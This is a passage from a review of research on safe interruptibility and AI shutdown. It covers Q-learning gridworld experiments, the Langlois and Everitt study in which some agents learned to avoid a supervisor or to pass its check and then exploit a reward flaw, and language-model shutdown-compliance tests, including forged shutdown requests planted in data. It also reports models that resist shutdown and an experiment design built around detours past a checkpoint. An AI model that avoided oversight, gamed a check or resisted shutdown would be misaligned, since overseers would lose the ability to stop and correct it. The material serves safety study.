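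The agent needs to explore, but if a press always worked and people stopped it on every visit to the hall, it would never try anything else there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail sometimes, and less often as training goes on. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, a press works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99% after 10,000. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable early on but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. A button that sometimes fails is acceptable for a robot that needs redirecting now and then, but much less so for an emergency stop.

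Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers wrote a correct reward function. The proofs don't depend on this assumption, because Q-learning ignores interruptions whatever reward it learns from. If Carey's faulty agent had learned with Q-learning, it would choose between the button state and the detour as it does under exact compensation.

As stated, the guarantee doesn't cover a shutdown that ends the run, because no other state is reachable from a permanent off state. If the robot starts afresh each morning, whether the guarantee holds depends on what the robot records. Suppose someone shuts it down in the hall on half its visits. If it records that it performed the shutdown action and got 0, its estimate for going on to the kitchen stays at 9 and it keeps using the hall. If it records that it tried to go to the kitchen and got 0, that estimate falls to 4.5. Entering the hall is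 then worth 3.5, so even a Q-learning robot takes the stairs.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, points out that a learner gets less reward when someone ends its trial early. One response is to switch off learning while the button is pressed, or to delete the interrupted runs. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting these runs is likely to introduce its own bias, since it leaves only the runs nobody chose to stop. Riedl and Harrison propose letting the agent finish the interrupted run in a simulation. If the simulated reward matches the real one, this is a form of compensation, with C equal to V.

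An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it does not prepare for interruptions. For example, if its owner stops it at two o'clock every morning, it may be carrying hot coffee when it stops. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* shows that an idealised agent that eventually learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment can also be safely interruptible, in a slightly weaker sense. Nobody could build this agent, because it is uncomputable, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist being stopped. MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) describes the work as formalising one piece of corrigibility, which concerns interventions in an agent's everyday actions and not changes to its goals.

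### Interruption in small simulated worlds

The early experiments agree with the theory. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grids that an agent moves through one square at a time. In one, the agent has to pass through a corridor with an interruption square, which has a 50% chance of holding it there until the run ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a few extra steps. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, up to 100 steps. A second score, which the agent never sees, counts only the runs without an interruption, so it favours agents that leave the button alone.

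Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps in each of 20 runs, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button that disables the interruption, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Getting this result from Rainbow required a small code change, so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed. Whether the coffee robot records the forced action or the proposed one makes the same difference.

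The agents in this experiment had a very strong incentive to avoid interruption. If the direct route takes ten steps, an agent that gets through earns 40 and one that gets stuck earns −100. The left side of the routing condition is then 0.5 × 140 = 70, while k is only a few steps. The experiment therefore shows that some trained agents disable an interruption when they gain a great deal by it. It does not show whether they would do so for a margin as thin as Carey's 0.07, which a learner might never detect among the other random variations in its reward.

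*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning methods and comes closer to testing a real detour around supervision. In its main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort, for a reward of −3. Nobody supervises an agent that chooses the simulation. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

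| Method | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

(The averages follow from the rewards. An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8.)

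Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its runs. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version, learned to stay where nobody would check it. The supervisor always intervenes, so q is 1 in the routing condition. An intervention turns a reward of 3 into −3, so the left side is 6, which is greater than the 2 the agent loses by choosing the simulation. As in Carey's game, the reward function is wrong and the supervisor is right to intervene, but the agent goes where she won't intervene.

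The evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most reward, found a worse policy, one that did not exploit the flaw in the simulation, passed the check and then exploited it in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, repeatedly triggered the supervisor's intervention. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two agents are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

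Langlois and Everitt found the same split when they tested the four methods on a version of the off-switch gridworld. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy disabled the switch, while those trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left it alone. In another gridworld, drinking a flask of whisky earns a small reward but then makes most of the agent's moves random. The Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents drank it, ignoring the loss of control for the same reason that they ignored interruptions.

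Whether a trained agent avoids interruption depends on whether the quantity its learning method ends up maximising includes the effect of the interruption. Leike and colleagues had instead distinguished methods that learn the value of the policy they are following from methods that can learn about a better policy while following another. That distinction doesn't predict the result, because Virtual Sarsa is of the first kind and still ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt conclude that many reinforcement learning methods systematically fail to maximise reward when someone changes the agent's actions. The argument that a reward-maximising agent will avoid shutdown therefore doesn't automatically apply to every agent trained on rewards.

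### The gridworlds with language models

Researchers have since tested language models in these worlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 a text version of the off-switch world. The models saw the grid and the available moves but were given no description of the goal, the rewards or the interruption. They had 50 steps per run instead of 100.

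| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The last model's hidden score was about the highest possible in its world. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked I, for an item to collect. It walked into the square, and after the interruption it concluded that it had picked the item up. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it avoids interruption. The same is true of GPT-4.1-mini's scores, since a model that never reaches the goal scores −50.

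Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four other gridworlds, so their work doesn't show how training would affect a language model's behaviour around the off switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the off-switch world to study language-model agents that learn from experience. In that version, the hidden score always equals the visible reward, so only the agent's path can show whether it behaved safely. Checking the path seems sensible anyway, given the misread square.

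### Whether language models stop when told

Most tests of language models are simpler and check whether the model stops when someone tells it to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) takes a recording of an AI agent at work, cuts it off at some point, inserts a request to shut down and records the model's reply. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it. Carrying on with the task also counts as non-compliance.

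The tests covered seven models and 50 tasks from each of three collections: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), jobs to do at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions with real developers (SWE-chat). Each model did each task with six wordings of the request, each inserted at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the tests from developers' sessions.

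In a smaller set of tests, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and sent the requests as plain text. They also planted 32 false requests in files and other data that each model read during its work. The right response to these was to carry on working.

| Model | Bugs, with check | Bugs, without | Command line, with check | Command line, without | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
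| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The pattern resembles the problem of the noisy human, because a forged request, like one made by mistake, is no evidence about whether the agent's plan is bad. Without the check, the models had to guess which requests were genuine. Those that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey forged ones, while Qwen and Fable 5 ignored almost all the forged requests and many genuine ones. With the check, Fable 5 complied with nearly every genuine request.

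Doubt doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed the request. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason, and Kimi took a warning about its budget as a reason to finish the fix quickly. A separate model sorted these explanations into categories. Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons don't establish what caused the behaviour.

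An earlier study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, found much higher rates. It tested thirteen models that learned of a coming shutdown while working through maths problems. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

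Thorstad accepts that this is some evidence of resistance in current models, but gives four reasons against inferring that future systems would resist when the stakes were catastrophic:

1. Continuing with the task would have done no significant harm.
2. This was a single study of a single task.
3. Most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one model out of thirteen.
4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models how to comply removed the resistance entirely, as did telling them the reason for the shutdown.

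The first reason still holds, since the tasks in *ShutdownMod* are ordinary programming. The second is weaker than it was, because Biyani and colleagues found some non-compliance across 150 tasks and sessions. As for the third, the newer Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models and Qwen was the least compliant, so a high rate of non-compliance in one model is probably a poor guide to its successors. The results support Thorstad's fourth point, since the signature check also makes a request clearer and usually helped a great deal.

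### Being told to stop and planning not to be told

None of these rates measures how often a model would take a detour. The request arrives in every *ShutdownMod* test, so the model has no opportunity to prevent it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never making the request.

A low rate of non-compliance doesn't make avoidance unlikely. Training a model to stop on request could give it the same incentive to avoid the button that the override gives Carey's agent, if the model also pursues its tasks by weighing what it would lose. We don't know whether current models do this. Two tests described earlier come closer to answering the question: Hudson's, in which language models could disable a monitor that would shut them down, and the one in which models could pay to change when they shut down. Neither varied how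 likely a shutdown was, or how much the model would lose by avoiding it, to find the point at which the models changed their behaviour.

A direct test of the routing condition would give an agent two routes to the same result, one through a checkpoint where an operator can stop it and a longer one that avoids the checkpoint. The agent would always have to stop when told, so it could protect its reward only through its choice of route. The experimenters would vary the chance that the operator presses the button, the reward lost by taking the longer route, and the error in the agent's reward function.

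With the coffee robot's numbers, where a press loses 9, and with presses at random, an agent that maximises its expected reward should choose as follows:

| Chance of a press | Expected loss | Detour loses 1 | Detour loses 3 | Detour loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Checkpoint |
| 20% | 1.8 | Detour | Checkpoint | Checkpoint |
| 50% | 4.5 | Detour | Detour | Checkpoint |

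An agent that ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does, should choose the checkpoint in all nine cases. A neutral agent of the kind Thornley proposes should do the same.

To vary the error in the reward, the experiment would compare an agent whose reward function included harm to the operator with one whose reward function left it out. The operator would press the button only when the errand was about to harm her. The first agent should then go through the checkpoint every time, because a press would save it from a loss. The second should choose as in the table. If both avoided the checkpoint equally often, even the agent with the correct reward would not be using a press as information.

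The experimenters would also need to run the same routes with no operator at the checkpoint, in case the agent preferred one route for another reason. For a language model, they could state the faulty reward in the prompt, but that would test only goals given in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues note that a model might resist more when pursuing a bad goal it acquired in training, and suggest testing models deliberately trained to have one.

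The choice of route would also have to look like ordinary work, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Biyani and colleagues asked other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 for the bug fixes and 0.98 for the command-line tasks. It was 0.79 for the sessions with real developers, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from actual use.
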